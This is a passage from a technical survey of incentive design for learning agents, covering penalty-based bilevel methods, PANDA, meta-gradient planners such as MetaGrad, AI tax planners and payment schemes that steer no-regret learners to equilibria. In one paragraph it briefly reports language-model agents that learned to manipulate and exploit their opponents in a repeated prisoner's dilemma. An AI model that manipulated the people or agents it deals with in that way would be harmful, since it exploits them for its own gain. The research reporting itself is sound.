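With λ = 0.5, the best proposal is that the agent always pulls for no payment, which scores 9.5. A real agent wouldn't pull, so the designer would get 0. With any λ above 1, the best proposal is the optimistic solution, in which the agent always pulls for a payment of 1.

With entropy regularisation, a finite λ always leaves some error. The table gives the solutions for an agent with temperature 0.1, for whom the best payment is 1.44:

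| Penalty λ | Payment | Proposed chance of a pull | Actual chance | Designer's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | Almost 100% | 90.0% | 7.90 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 8.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 98.9% | 98.8% | 8.46 |

With a weak penalty, the designer overestimates how willing the agent is to pull and so pays it too little. A stronger penalty reduces this error but makes the function steeper, so the search has to take smaller steps.

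The main advantage of the penalty is that its gradient needs only first derivatives. A small change in w affects an agent's best achievable value through the rewards its best response collects. The best response may also change slightly, but this has no first-order effect on the agent's value because the response was already optimal. The designer therefore doesn't need the large matrix in the hypergradient formula.

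The designer still has to find each agent's best response, but with the other agents' policies fixed, this is an ordinary single-agent problem. *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function* (2019) avoids solving it by replacing each best response with one gradient step. The resulting measure is zero exactly where no agent can improve to first order. If each agent's reward is concave in its own strategy, these points are the Nash equilibria, but in Markov games an agent's value is generally not concave in its policy.

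### Penalties in zero-sum Markov games

A penalty is useful only if the search can reduce it. If G were positive but flat at some set of policies, the search could get stuck there, away from any equilibrium. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, prove that this can't happen in regularised zero-sum Markov games. Whenever G is positive, some allowed change in the policies reduces it at a rate of at least

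(1 − γ) × minₛ ρ(s) × G,

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The guaranteed rate can be low. With γ = 0.9 and 100 equally likely starting states, it is 0.001 × G.

At each step, their algorithm trains an approximate best response for each player against the other's current policy, then moves w and both policies along the gradient of the penalised payoff. To keep G below δ, λ must be on the order of 1/δ. The algorithm is guaranteed to approach a stationary point of the penalised problem, where no small change improves the penalised payoff to first order. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to λ/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the allowed size of the squared gradient.

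Shen and colleagues tested the penalty method on five randomly generated zero-sum games with 10 states and five actions per player. The players' original rewards lay between 0 and 1, and the designer could add up to 0.2 for each combination of state and actions. They compared the penalty method with a meta-gradient method, which differentiates through the agents' learning updates, and with no incentive design. Both design methods brought G close to zero. The designer earned more with either method than with no design, and earned the most with the penalty method. The designer's objective in this experiment did not include the cost of incentives.

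### PANDA

A stationary point of the penalised problem may not be one for the original problem. Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, close this gap with an algorithm called PANDA (penalty-augmented Nikaido-Isoda descent-ascent). It also works with gradients estimated from sampled episodes. PANDA keeps four policies, which are the two players' proposed policies and a best response to each. For every update of w, it does the following:

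1. Improve each best response by one gradient step against the opponent's proposed policy.
2. Use the best responses to estimate G, and move the proposed policies one step towards a higher penalised payoff.
3. Repeat these two steps K times, starting from the policies left over from the previous update.
4. Adjust w, using the direct effect on the designer's payoff and the estimated effect on G.

The old policies are a good starting point because w has changed only slightly, so K needs to grow only logarithmically as the designer demands more accuracy.

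Let ε be the allowed average size of the squared hypergradient. PANDA needs on the order of 1/ε updates of w and 1/ε³ sampled episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The penalty causes an error of about 1/λ in the hypergradient, so λ must be on the order of 1/√ε to make the squared error as small as ε. But λ also multiplies the sampling noise, so each estimate needs about 1/ε² episodes. Halving ε doubles the number of updates and quadruples the episodes per estimate, which takes about eight times as many episodes in total.

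PANDA and the method of Wang and colleagues both need on the order of 1/ε updates. Each PANDA update takes less computation because it avoids second derivatives, and PANDA's guarantee covers sampling noise, which the analysis of Wang and colleagues does not include.

The proof relies on two demanding assumptions. The first is that every action's probability stays above some fixed positive level, although no step in the algorithm enforces this. The second is that, for a large enough λ, the penalised problem satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that, for a fixed w, the squared gradient with respect to the policies is at least proportional to the gap between the penalised payoff and its maximum. Under this condition, the search over policies can't get stuck at a poor solution. Zheng, King and Lu prove a version of the condition for G alone but assume it for the combination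 of G and the designer's payoff.

They first tested PANDA on a random game with five states and three actions per player. With the same number of environment steps, it earned the designer more reward than the meta-gradient method, Wang and colleagues' method and the earlier penalty method. It also came close to a benchmark that calculated exact hypergradients. With λ = 1, the designer's reward looked high but the players were far from equilibrium, as in the lever game with a weak penalty. With λ = 4, they were almost at equilibrium, and λ = 10 slightly reduced the designer's reward.

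In the other test, a sentinel tries to catch an intruder before it reaches a target on a 5 × 5 grid. The winner receives 10 and the loser −10. The designer wants the sentinel to stay out of six restricted cells and can add at most 0.05 to the reward at each step, or less than 1 over a full 20-step episode. With the same number of episodes, PANDA led to fewer visits to these cells than the other methods, and it also did best on a 20 × 20 grid.

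Each result is an average over only three random seeds. The grid tests used neural networks, whereas the theory covers policies with a separate parameter for each state and action. All the compared methods ran 10 inner iterations per update of w, so the tests don't show how much time PANDA saves over training the players to convergence each time.

### Side payments to independent agents

The penalty is simpler in the setting of Wei and colleagues, where agents do not affect one another's states or rewards. Each agent's best response is then its own optimal policy. This setting excludes congestion and would also exclude the lake game.

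Let xᵢ(s, a) be the non-negative payment to agent i for taking action a in state s, and let Vᵢ* be the most the agent can earn with these payments. Wei and colleagues replace the requirement that every policy be optimal with one constraint:

q(x, π) = Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(πᵢ; xᵢ) − Vᵢ*(xᵢ) ] ≥ 0.

No agent can earn more than its optimum, so q is at most zero, and the constraint holds only if every agent's policy is optimal. For agents of this kind, q is the negative of G.

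The algorithm moves the payments and policies in the direction ∇J + λ∇q. It chooses a new λ at each step:

λ = max( η − ⟨∇J, ∇q⟩/‖∇q‖², 0 ),

where η is a positive constant. If raising the designer's payoff also brings the agents closer to their optimal policies, λ can be small or zero. If the two aims conflict, λ becomes large enough for the combined step to increase q to first order.

The effect of a payment on q depends on how often agents collect it. If the proposed policy takes a robot to a cell more often than the robot's optimal policy would, raising the payment at that cell increases the value of the proposed policy more than the optimal value, which brings q closer to zero. The designer needs each agent's optimal policy to make this comparison, so it still has to solve or approximate a separate decision problem for each agent at every step.

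The problem can have several stationary points. In one example, a payment of 1 is enough to redirect agent 1, and a payment of 2 is enough to redirect agent 2. The designer earns 5 if one agent changes course and 6 if both do:

| Payment to agent 1 | Payment to agent 2 | Designer's net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

All four are stationary points, because raising a payment slightly costs money without changing behaviour, and lowering a positive one slightly loses an agent. Only the second is the global optimum.

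The same difficulty appears in a 6 × 6 gridworld with two robots that sometimes slip sideways. Each robot earns 10 at its main goal and 8 at a less desired one, while the designer wants both to finish at the less desired goals. It can offer each robot a payment at one of these cells, and its objective subtracts 0.1 times the payments. Wei and colleagues started with payments of 2 and three different sets of policies:

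| Starting policies | Final payments | Designer's value before costs | Designer's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robots | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Best for the designer | 3.23 and 4.36 | 9.70 | 8.94 |
| Robot 1 likely to reach a less desired goal, robot 2 unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

In all three runs, the robots' total shortfall from their optimal values was below 0.0003, so the constraint nearly held. The results differed because of the starting point. Starting from what the robots would already do led to almost no improvement, while starting from the behaviour the designer wanted led to payments that supported it. A designer using this method should therefore try several starting points and keep the best result.

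The convergence theorem shows that after K steps of size ξ, a measure combining the remaining gradient with the agents' shortfall is at most on the order of √ξ + √(1/(ξK)). With a fixed step size, this bound does not go to zero, so a longer run needs smaller steps. If ξ is proportional to 1/√K, halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The theorem also requires q to be differentiable at every step, which can fail when a payment leaves an agent indifferent, as the cheapest effective payments in the example above do.

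### Comparing the methods

None of these methods has a convergence guarantee for general-sum Markov games, in which the agents' interests are not strictly opposed. G is still zero exactly at equilibrium in such games, but the proofs for the penalty methods use the zero-sum structure. In all four methods, the designer also needs a model of the agents' rewards.

| Method | Type of game | Main assumptions | Information and computation needed | Guarantee |
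|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One-shot games with several agents or a large population | One strongly stable equilibrium for each w, and a strongly concave designer's payoff | Current actions and derivatives of marginal rewards, with a linear system to solve in each round | Global optimum |
| Shen and colleagues | Regularised two-player zero-sum Markov games | Smooth values, and every state reachable | First derivatives and an approximate best response for each player | Stationary point of the penalised problem |
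| PANDA | Regularised two-player zero-sum Markov games | Action probabilities bounded away from zero, and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition | Sampled episodes and first derivatives | Stationary point of the original regularised problem |
| Wei and colleagues | Separate decision problems, linked only through the designer's payoff | Bounded rewards and payments, a smooth payment cost, and a differentiable constraint at every step | First derivatives and each agent's optimal policy | Stationary point of the optimistic problem |

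## How can the designer steer agents while they learn?

The single-loop method of Liu and colleagues changes the rewards while the agents are still adjusting, but it aims at an equilibrium. A designer can instead aim at the learning process, by working out how a change in w would alter the agents' next policy update and whether the designer's payoff would be higher afterwards. This suits agents with neural-network policies, which may need millions of steps to reach an equilibrium, if they reach one at all. The derivative the designer needs is called a meta-gradient because the designer differentiates through the agents' gradient steps.

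### Differentiating through one update

Suppose agent i's policy has parameters θᵢ. After each episode, or complete play of the game, the agent moves them in the direction that raises its own modified value:

θᵢ′ = θᵢ + α ∂Vᵢ(θ; w)/∂θᵢ,

where α is the learning rate. The reward modification is part of Vᵢ, so the new parameters depend on w. By the chain rule, the designer's payoff in the next episode changes with w at the rate

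dJ/dw = Σᵢ (∂θᵢ′/∂w)ᵀ ∂J/∂θᵢ′, with ∂θᵢ′/∂w = α ∂²Vᵢ/∂θᵢ∂w.

The first factor is how w changes the agent's step, and the second is how much the designer gains when the policy moves that way. A designer who also wants to limit what it pays subtracts the derivative of the cost.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other agent gets 0. If the agents cooperate with probabilities p and q, the first earns 1 − p + 3q on average, and their total is 2 + 2p + 2q. The designer offers a bonus b for cooperating. If p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), the first agent's step is α(b − 1)p(1 − p). When both agents have the same p, the meta-gradient of their total is

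4α[p(1 − p)]².

This is positive even while b is below 1 and the agents are learning to defect, because a larger bonus slows them down.

A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would miss this effect. It compares each bonus with the total in the same episode. The agents chose p and q before they learned from that bonus, so the total doesn't depend on b. If the designer also counts payments, it sees only their cost.

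The meta-gradient has a weakness too, because it gives the designer almost no guidance once cooperation has nearly disappeared. It is 0.14α when the agents cooperate 25% of the time, but about 360 times smaller when they cooperate 1% of the time.

It also counts only the gain from one update. In the lake game, the designer who earns 2 per unit of effort should settle on a subsidy of 0.5. The earlier figure of 0.8 for a single learning step assumed a learning rate of 1. With a rate of 0.1, the result is much worse unless the designer differentiates through more updates:

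| Updates the designer differentiates through | Subsidy it settles on | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.61 (a toll) | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.96 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 3.00 |
| Full response | 0.50 | 3.00 |

With one update, the designer weighs the full payment against a small part of the agents' response, so incentives look too expensive.

### An early planner for two-player games

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built an early planner of this kind. It observes both agents' actions and gives each agent an extra reward or punishment of up to 3. Its goal is the agents' total intrinsic value V after their next update, which it approximates by

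V(θ′) ≈ V(θ) + Σᵢ (θᵢ′ − θᵢ)ᵀ ∂V/∂θᵢ.

The planner therefore needs derivatives only at the agents' current policies. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses the same kind of approximation for a single learner. It assumes that the derivative changes by at most a constant times the change in the policy.

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on the prisoner's dilemma above, a Stag Hunt and Chicken, a game in which each agent wants to defect against a cooperator but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. Agents started by cooperating 25% of the time and trained for 4,000 episodes. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs:

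| Game | No planner | With planner | 4,000 episodes after switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the Stag Hunt, cooperation lasted without the planner because it was already an equilibrium. In the other two games, the planner had to stay active, but its rewards and punishments shrank. In the prisoner's dilemma, it first rewarded cooperation, which took less intervention than punishing defection while most actions were defections. Once cooperation was common, it switched to punishing defection, which it rarely had to do.

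The planner gave the cost of payments a weight of only 0.0002, and the one-step formula suggests why the weight had to be small. At the start, with a learning rate of 0.01, each unit of a simple cooperation bonus would raise the next total by 0.0014 and the paper's cost measure by 0.35, so any weight above about 0.004 would have pushed the bonus down.

These results used exact derivatives. When the planner estimated them from sampled play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, though it was still 96.0% in the Stag Hunt. Average payments in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round. In another test, the planner could only move rewards between the agents, which cannot make joint hunting more attractive to both at once. Mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt averaged 69.2% in this test, with large differences between runs.

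The planner also needs the agents' policy parameters. Baumann and colleagues proposed estimating hidden parameters from observed actions but left testing this to future work.

They adapted their method from LOLA, an algorithm that lets a player anticipate its opponent's learning and steer it to the player's own advantage. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents that steered their opponents this way averaged a reward of 3.97 per step in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while their opponents averaged at most 0.07. The steering agents cooperated for longer before exploiting opponents that initially defected more. Another algorithm, LIO, lets agents give one another rewards, and each agent learns which rewards change the others' behaviour to its benefit. An outside designer doesn't need agents that can do this, and a designer that maximises the agents' total reward has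 no reason to exploit any of them.

### MetaGrad

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to Markov games with neural-network policies. In their method, MetaGrad, payments come from an incentive function, which is itself a neural network. It takes in the state and the joint action and puts out payments or tax rates, and w is the list of its weights. Training repeats five steps:

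1. The agents play an episode under the current incentive function.
2. Each agent updates its policy from that episode. The designer repeats the calculation on a copy, which records how each new policy depends on w.
3. The updated agents play a new episode.
4. The designer scores the new episode by its own objective and adjusts w along the meta-gradient.
5. The agents use the new episode for their next update, so each round needs only one new episode.

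The designer needs the new episode because the old one shows how the agents behaved before they learned from the incentives. The factor ∂J/∂θᵢ′ depends on the updated policies, so the designer has to estimate it from actions those policies chose. Yang and colleagues call this online cross-validation, and it resembles testing a statistical model on data not used to fit it. Earlier meta-gradient methods for single agents did not do this.

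The new episode's score doesn't include the payments that caused the update, so the designer subtracts their cost separately. In the Escape Room experiment, the cost term had a learning rate about 13 times smaller than the rest of the objective.

MetaGrad needs the agents' parameters, gradients and learning rule, but not a model of the transitions between states. The agents' rewards must also be differentiable with respect to the payments. In the tax experiment, the network that sets the taxes doesn't take the agents' skills or utility functions as inputs, but the gradient calculation still reproduces every step from tax to reward, including the utility function. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the real policies with models trained to imitate observed behaviour, but their experiments used the real policies.

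### Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each of them loses 1 for pulling it. No agent pulls the lever without an extra reward from the designer, who can add up to 2 for each action.

When two of five agents must pull, the best outcome is worth about 26, which is 30 from three exits minus 2 for pulling and slightly more than 2 in payments. When five of ten agents must pull, it is worth about 40 (50 − 5 − 5). MetaGrad reached both values. In a two-agent version, the agent that learned to pull received a payment of slightly more than 1, and payments to the other fell to zero.

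Yang and colleagues also trained a planner by ordinary reinforcement learning, as in the AI Economist. Only one of its eight runs succeeded, and that run used the same random seed as the search for its training settings. A payment in one episode changes behaviour only in later ones, when the planner may be offering something else, so the planner can attribute the gain to the wrong payment. Baumann and colleagues' method learned more slowly than MetaGrad in the two-agent version and was unstable, so Yang and colleagues stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes.

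Cleanup poses the same dilemma as the Clean-up game described earlier, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans up. Two agents played it on a 7 × 7 map, with ten runs per method. Under MetaGrad, one agent cleaned in return for incentives while the other picked apples, and their total reward was high. Under the ordinary planner, both agents cleaned only occasionally and competed for the apples that appeared, so their total reward stayed low.

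### Taxes

The third experiment used a smaller version of the AI Economist's economy, with four runs per method. Each episode had 100 steps and ten tax periods, and the planner again maximised equality times productivity.

When the agents started untrained, MetaGrad's taxes led to higher measured welfare than either US federal tax rates or Yang and colleagues' version of the AI Economist planner. Incomes were less equal than under the US rates, but the agents produced more. MetaGrad taxed the lowest bracket more heavily than the US system does and did not tax the top bracket much more than the others. Less skilled agents still had higher incomes than under the US rates, both before and after redistribution, because the agents traded more.

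The results were less stable when the agents had first trained in an economy without taxes. Welfare dropped abruptly in one of the four MetaGrad runs after about 150,000 episodes, while the other three achieved higher welfare than the US tax rates did. The ordinary planner reached high welfare for a time but did not end above the level under the US rates, although the original AI Economist planner had. Yang and colleagues think the extra training settings that the ordinary planner needs were hard to tune. The experiment is weak evidence about which planner is better, because it used only four runs and a reimplementation of the ordinary planner.

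### How a short horizon misled the tax planner

In one run with pre-trained agents, measured welfare rose to an early peak around episode 1,300. The planner had set high taxes on skilled agents, and incomes after redistribution were almost equal. The agents then learned that extra work no longer paid, and productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. The planner changed the taxes, and between episodes 25,000 and 100,000 productivity recovered while equality stayed roughly constant. Measured welfare was higher at episode 1,300 than at episode 100,000, even though the agents earned less before redistribution.

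The planner went wrong because taxes equalise incomes immediately but change effort slowly. Take the earlier example of two agents who earn 30 and 10 and score 20. A designer taxes all income at rate t and shares out the revenue equally, which raises equality from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5t. Suppose total income then moves gradually towards 40(1 − t), with the two agents' shares unchanged. The best permanent tax is zero, but a designer who maximises each period's score chooses differently:

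| Share of the adjustment agents make per period | First tax | First score | Final tax | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 36 | 82% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 22.5 | 33% | 17.8 |
| 90% | 6% | 20.1 | 5% | 19.9 |

When agents adjust more slowly, the first result looks better but the final result is worse. The objective contributes to the error because redistribution raises the score immediately by increasing equality, while the resulting loss of production lowers it only later. A score based on total income alone would not have risen with redistribution, but it would ignore inequality.

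A short horizon can also distort the choice of training settings. For the tax experiment, Yang and colleagues trained with 128 candidate settings and eliminated the worse half every 500 episodes, which leaves one after 3,500 episodes. In the run described above, episode 3,500 would come after the early peak but well before productivity reached its lowest point.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how welfare changes when a planner waits longer between tax changes. In its simulation, a language-model planner set new taxes for 100 language-model workers at the start of each tax year. The planner achieved 62.3% of the best possible welfare with 8-step years, 84.9% with 64-step years and 90.0% with 128-step years. Doubling the year again brought no further gain. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new rates. The runs with longer years also had more steps in total,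 although the planner made a broadly similar number of decisions in most of them.

Yang and colleagues defend looking only one update ahead, arguing that the agents' full response to a temporary incentive doesn't necessarily show the best direction for the next change, and that only the final incentives matter. The recovery in the tax run is consistent with their argument, but the lake game shows that one-step updates can settle on the wrong incentive.

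### Later tests and successors

Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, tested MetaGrad in three other games, with ten runs per method. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples faster than they can regrow. Clean Up was a seven-agent version of the cleaning dilemma, and the third game was an Escape Room with three levers, of which a different one could be active in each episode. MetaGrad did not converge in any of them:

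| Method | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGrad | 16.5 | 16.4 | 2.5 |
| AI Economist planner | 44.7 | 43.9 | 23.5 |
| Simple bandit | 44.0 | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| Language model (GPT-4o mini) | 46.4 | 35.6 | 25.3 |

The figures are the designer's average payoffs. The bandit usually repeats the payments that have worked best so far and sometimes tries others at random.

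MetaGrad failed in the Escape Room variant, where it raised the payments for both the correct lever and the door to their maximum. It also failed in the original Escape Room when Gasztowtt and colleagues left out the cost of payments. In Clean Up, the initial payments also rewarded actions other than cleaning and picking apples, and the agents stopped doing anything useful. The designer could then learn almost nothing from their updates, much as the meta-gradient in the prisoner's dilemma vanishes when nobody cooperates.

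The comparison does not isolate the effect of the meta-gradient, because the agents had one episode to adapt under MetaGrad and between 5 and 2,000 under the other methods. Gasztowtt and colleagues also say they may have missed the right training settings. They found that fixed payments worked as well in the original Escape Room as payments based on observations of the agents, so MetaGrad's success there doesn't show that payments need to respond to the state.

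Looking further ahead requires more memory, but the method of Corecco and colleagues reduces the amount needed. They differentiated through 400 updates to design auctions with a network of about 200,000 weights. For an auction with 25 rounds, their method used about one-twentieth of the memory of standard backpropagation, which could not handle 50 rounds on the same processor. The auctions earned more than designs found without gradients and more than first-price auctions, in which the highest bidders win and pay their bids. This method scales much further than MetaGrad, but it requires interchangeable agents and a known model of the game.

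Other successors don't need the agents' parameters. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that their method reaches the social optimum under any learning rule that eventually tracks the equilibrium, as long as incentives change more slowly than the agents' strategies. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner sets each season's incentives using noisy records of what the agents did in earlier seasons.

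*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that infers each agent's hidden traits, such as skills and preferences, from its behaviour. The model predicts how the agents will respond to new incentives, so the designer can practise on it and needs fewer real trials. In tests on taxes, team coordination and facility placement, this designer earned more reward than standard reinforcement-learning methods. But the model assumes that an agent with given traits always responds to an incentive the same way, so it leaves out the gradual learning that misled MetaGrad's tax planner.

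## How little can steering cost if agents only avoid regret?

A designer using MetaGrad has to reproduce each agent's learning step. A designer who doesn't know how the agents learn needs a guarantee that holds for many learning rules. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* provides one by assuming only that the agents avoid regret. It shows that the average payment needed to bring them to an equilibrium can shrink towards zero.

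### Regret

An agent's regret is what it would have earned by playing the best fixed action in every round, given what the others did, minus what it actually earned.

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the Stag Hunt with a partner that hunts in eight of them. Always hunting would have earned 8 × 5 = 40, and always gathering 8 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 36. The agent hunted in seven rounds, five of them with its partner, and gathered in the other three, when its partner hunted. It earned 5 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 37, so its regret is 40 − 37 = 3, or 0.3 per round.

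A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret tends to zero whatever the others do. Many standard algorithms have this property, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have earned more. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of √(T log m) on this algorithm's regret after T rounds, for m actions and rewards between 0 and 1. With two actions, this bound is 83 after 10,000 rounds and 833 after a million, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.008 to 0.0008.

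Assuming that agents avoid regret is weaker than assuming that they play an equilibrium. Agents that play a Nash equilibrium in every round never have positive regret, but agents can also avoid regret without settling at an equilibrium. Suppose two agents both hunt in odd rounds and both gather in even rounds. Each earns 3.5 on average. An agent that always hunted would have earned 2.5, and one that always gathered would have earned 3, so neither agent has any regret. No-regret learners also don't need to know one another's rewards or compute an equilibrium, which is believed to be intractable in large games.

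Agents that only avoid regret may still settle on a bad equilibrium. Two agents that gather forever, for example, have no regret, because neither could have done better by hunting alone.

### The steering problem

Agents play the same game for T rounds, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The designer knows the game and an upper limit on the agents' regret, and has chosen a target equilibrium, which for now is pure. In each round it offers non-negative payments that can depend on what all the agents do. These payments count as part of the agents' rewards, and so of their regret. As T grows, the designer wants two quantities to approach zero:

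- the average realised payment per round
- the distance between average play and the target, which adds up, over all outcomes, the difference between how often each occurs and how often it would occur at the target.

The total payment can keep growing even if the average payment per round approaches zero. For example, if the average over T rounds is T^(−1/4), the designer has paid 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and a million after 100 million rounds.

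### A bonus plus compensation

In a one-shot game that the agents repeat, the payment rule is simple. An agent that plays its part in the target receives a small bonus α, plus 1 if any other agent has deviated. An agent that deviates receives nothing. With the Stag Hunt's rewards divided by 5 and α = 0.1, the induced game is

| | Hunt | Gather |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1, 0.8 |
| **Gather** | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

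The payment of 1 compensates an agent when others deviate, like the free promise to a lone hunter in k-implementation. It is large enough in any game because no reward exceeds 1. If the others play their parts, an agent that deviates gains nothing, because the target is an equilibrium, and loses the bonus. If someone else deviates, the agent gets at least 1 + α for playing its part and at most 1 for anything else. In both cases the target action is better by at least α, so it is strictly dominant.

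This advantage turns a limit on regret into a limit on deviations. Suppose an agent's average regret is at most r, and it deviates in a share δ of the rounds. Each deviation costs it at least α compared with always playing its part, so its average regret is at least αδ. Therefore

δ ≤ r/α.

The designer pays an agent at most α in every round, plus 1 in rounds when another agent deviates. With n agents, the average payment to each is at most

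α + (n − 1)r/α.

A larger bonus α costs more directly but reduces deviations, and so the compensation paid for them. For two agents, the bound on the average payment is lowest at α = √r. If r = 0.01, the bonus is 0.1, each agent deviates in at most 10% of rounds, and the average payment to each is at most 0.2. If r = 0.0001, these figures fall to 0.01, 1% and 0.02. When total regret grows as √T, r falls as T^(−1/2), so the bounds on the deviation rate and the average payment both fall as T^(−1/4).

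The designer needs the bonus α only because an agent may be indifferent between staying at the target and deviating. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that leaves joint hunting already loses 0.2, so the designer could set α to zero. Each agent would then deviate in at most a fraction r/0.2 of the rounds. The average payment would also be at most r/0.2, and both bounds would fall as T^(−1/2).

### Why a fixed total budget fails

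The total payment must be allowed to grow. Suppose the designer has a total of 10 units to spend, and two agents play a coordination game with a good equilibrium and a bad one. For the first 100 rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the induced game. After that, they play the bad equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the payments. The designer can disrupt it only by offering more than 1/2 in total for some combination of actions. The agents then play that combination, collect the money and go back to the bad equilibrium as soon as they can.

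The designer's budget covers at most 20 such interruptions. The agents' regret stays below 2√T, so they are no-regret learners, but they play the bad equilibrium in all but 120 rounds. A larger budget only delays this result.

The argument shows that no fixed budget is enough to steer some no-regret learners, but one may be enough for others. In Baumann and colleagues' Stag Hunt experiments, cooperation lasted after they switched the planner off.

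### When the designer sees only the moves

In a sequential game, a strategy specifies what an agent would do at every point where it might have to move, including points that play never reaches. A designer that runs the agents' code might see these full strategies (full feedback), but most designers see only the moves that agents make (trajectory feedback).

With full feedback, the designer can pay each agent the difference between what its strategy would earn if everyone else followed the target and what it earns against their actual strategies. The agent then has the same incentives as if everyone else followed the target. The designer adds a small bonus for following the target. It also adds an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own strategy, to keep the payment from being negative. No payment exceeds 3 per round, and the T^(−1/4) rates still hold.

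With trajectory feedback, no constant limit on payments is enough for every game. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* proves this with a version of the Stag Hunt for n agents. In most rounds, one agent, picked at random, chooses alone and earns 1/2 for gathering or nothing for hunting. With probability 1/(n + 1), the agents instead choose one after another, starting with a random agent. If all hunt, each earns 1, but if anyone gathers, the round ends and nobody earns anything. An agent cannot tell which kind of round it is in.

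Each agent earns twice as much on average if all hunt as if all gather, but both are equilibria. Suppose all gather, and the designer wants to persuade one agent to hunt. It has two options:

- **Pay the agent for hunting alone.** The agent would also collect this payment after everyone had switched to hunting, so the average payment would not vanish.
- **Pay the agent when it starts a group hunt and the next agent gathers.** This payment would stop once everyone hunted. But the situation arises with probability only 1/(n(n + 1)), while the agent gives up 1/2 with probability 1/(n + 1). The payment therefore has to exceed n/2.

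With 100 agents, the payment would have to exceed 50 in a game where nobody can earn more than 1. For any payment limit P, there is a game with about 4P agents in which steering is impossible, even if the agents have no regret. This does not show that payments must keep growing in any particular game.

The designer can still succeed if the limit on payments is allowed to grow with T. Under a rule called TrajectorySteer, each agent gets a small payment α if all the moves in the round followed the target. If someone deviated, each agent that followed the target gets a large payment P. An agent's gain from complying depends on whether the others comply, so the target is not dominant and the proof has to show that the agents converge together. With P growing as T^(1/8) and α shrinking as T^(−1/8), the average payment falls as T^(−1/8) and the distance from the target falls as T^(−1/4).

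These rates are of little use for estimating practical budgets. In a game with 10 possible outcomes and regret of √T, the theorem guarantees an average payment below 0.1 only after more than 10¹⁹ rounds.

### Why randomised targets need recommendations

Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they don't, and a third party loses 10 whenever they match. In the best equilibrium for the three together, both agents choose at random, because they then match only half the time.

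Vanishing payments alone cannot steer every pair of no-regret learners to this equilibrium. Agents that play an equilibrium of the induced game in every round, and a pure one if possible, never have positive regret. If they match, the third party loses 10. If they reliably choose different actions, the designer must be paying each of them at least 2, since either could gain 2 by switching. They randomise only if the induced game has no pure equilibrium, which requires payments above 2 for both outcomes in which their actions differ. The agents therefore continue to match unless the designer continues to make substantial payments.

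The designer can solve this by randomising for the agents, privately recommending a random action to each one in every round. An agent can't infer the other's recommendation from its own, so it is indifferent between the two actions, and a small bonus for following the recommendation is enough to persuade it. The designer can also check whether each agent complied.

Following recommendations is a pure strategy in the game that includes them, so the same payment rules work, with the same rates. The designer can now steer agents to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, which is a rule for making recommendations under which no agent gains by disobeying while the others obey. The recommendations may use information that the agents don't have.

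### Finding the target while steering

The designer may know what it wants to maximise but not which equilibrium is best. It can compute the best one first, but in a large game this takes a lot of computation. OnlineSteer, from the same paper, improves the recommendations while the agents learn. The designer runs a no-regret algorithm that favours recommendations with a high payoff for the designer and penalises each one according to how much the agents would gain by disobeying it and playing their current strategies. With full feedback, the average payment, the agents' distance from the recommendations and the designer's shortfall from the best equilibrium all fall as T^(−1/6). The same rate holds in one-shot games when the designer sees only the agents' actions.

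The paper left open whether a designer could do this in sequential games with trajectory feedback. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) proved that a designer can, even without knowing the agents' rewards. The targets are extensive-form correlated equilibria, in which each agent receives a recommendation only when it has to move. But the proof requires a stronger assumption about learning. The designer labels each round with a context, and agents must avoid regret separately within each context. In simulations of a Stag Hunt, agents learned to follow recommendations almost immediately, but the recommendations took much longer to concentrate on joint hunting.

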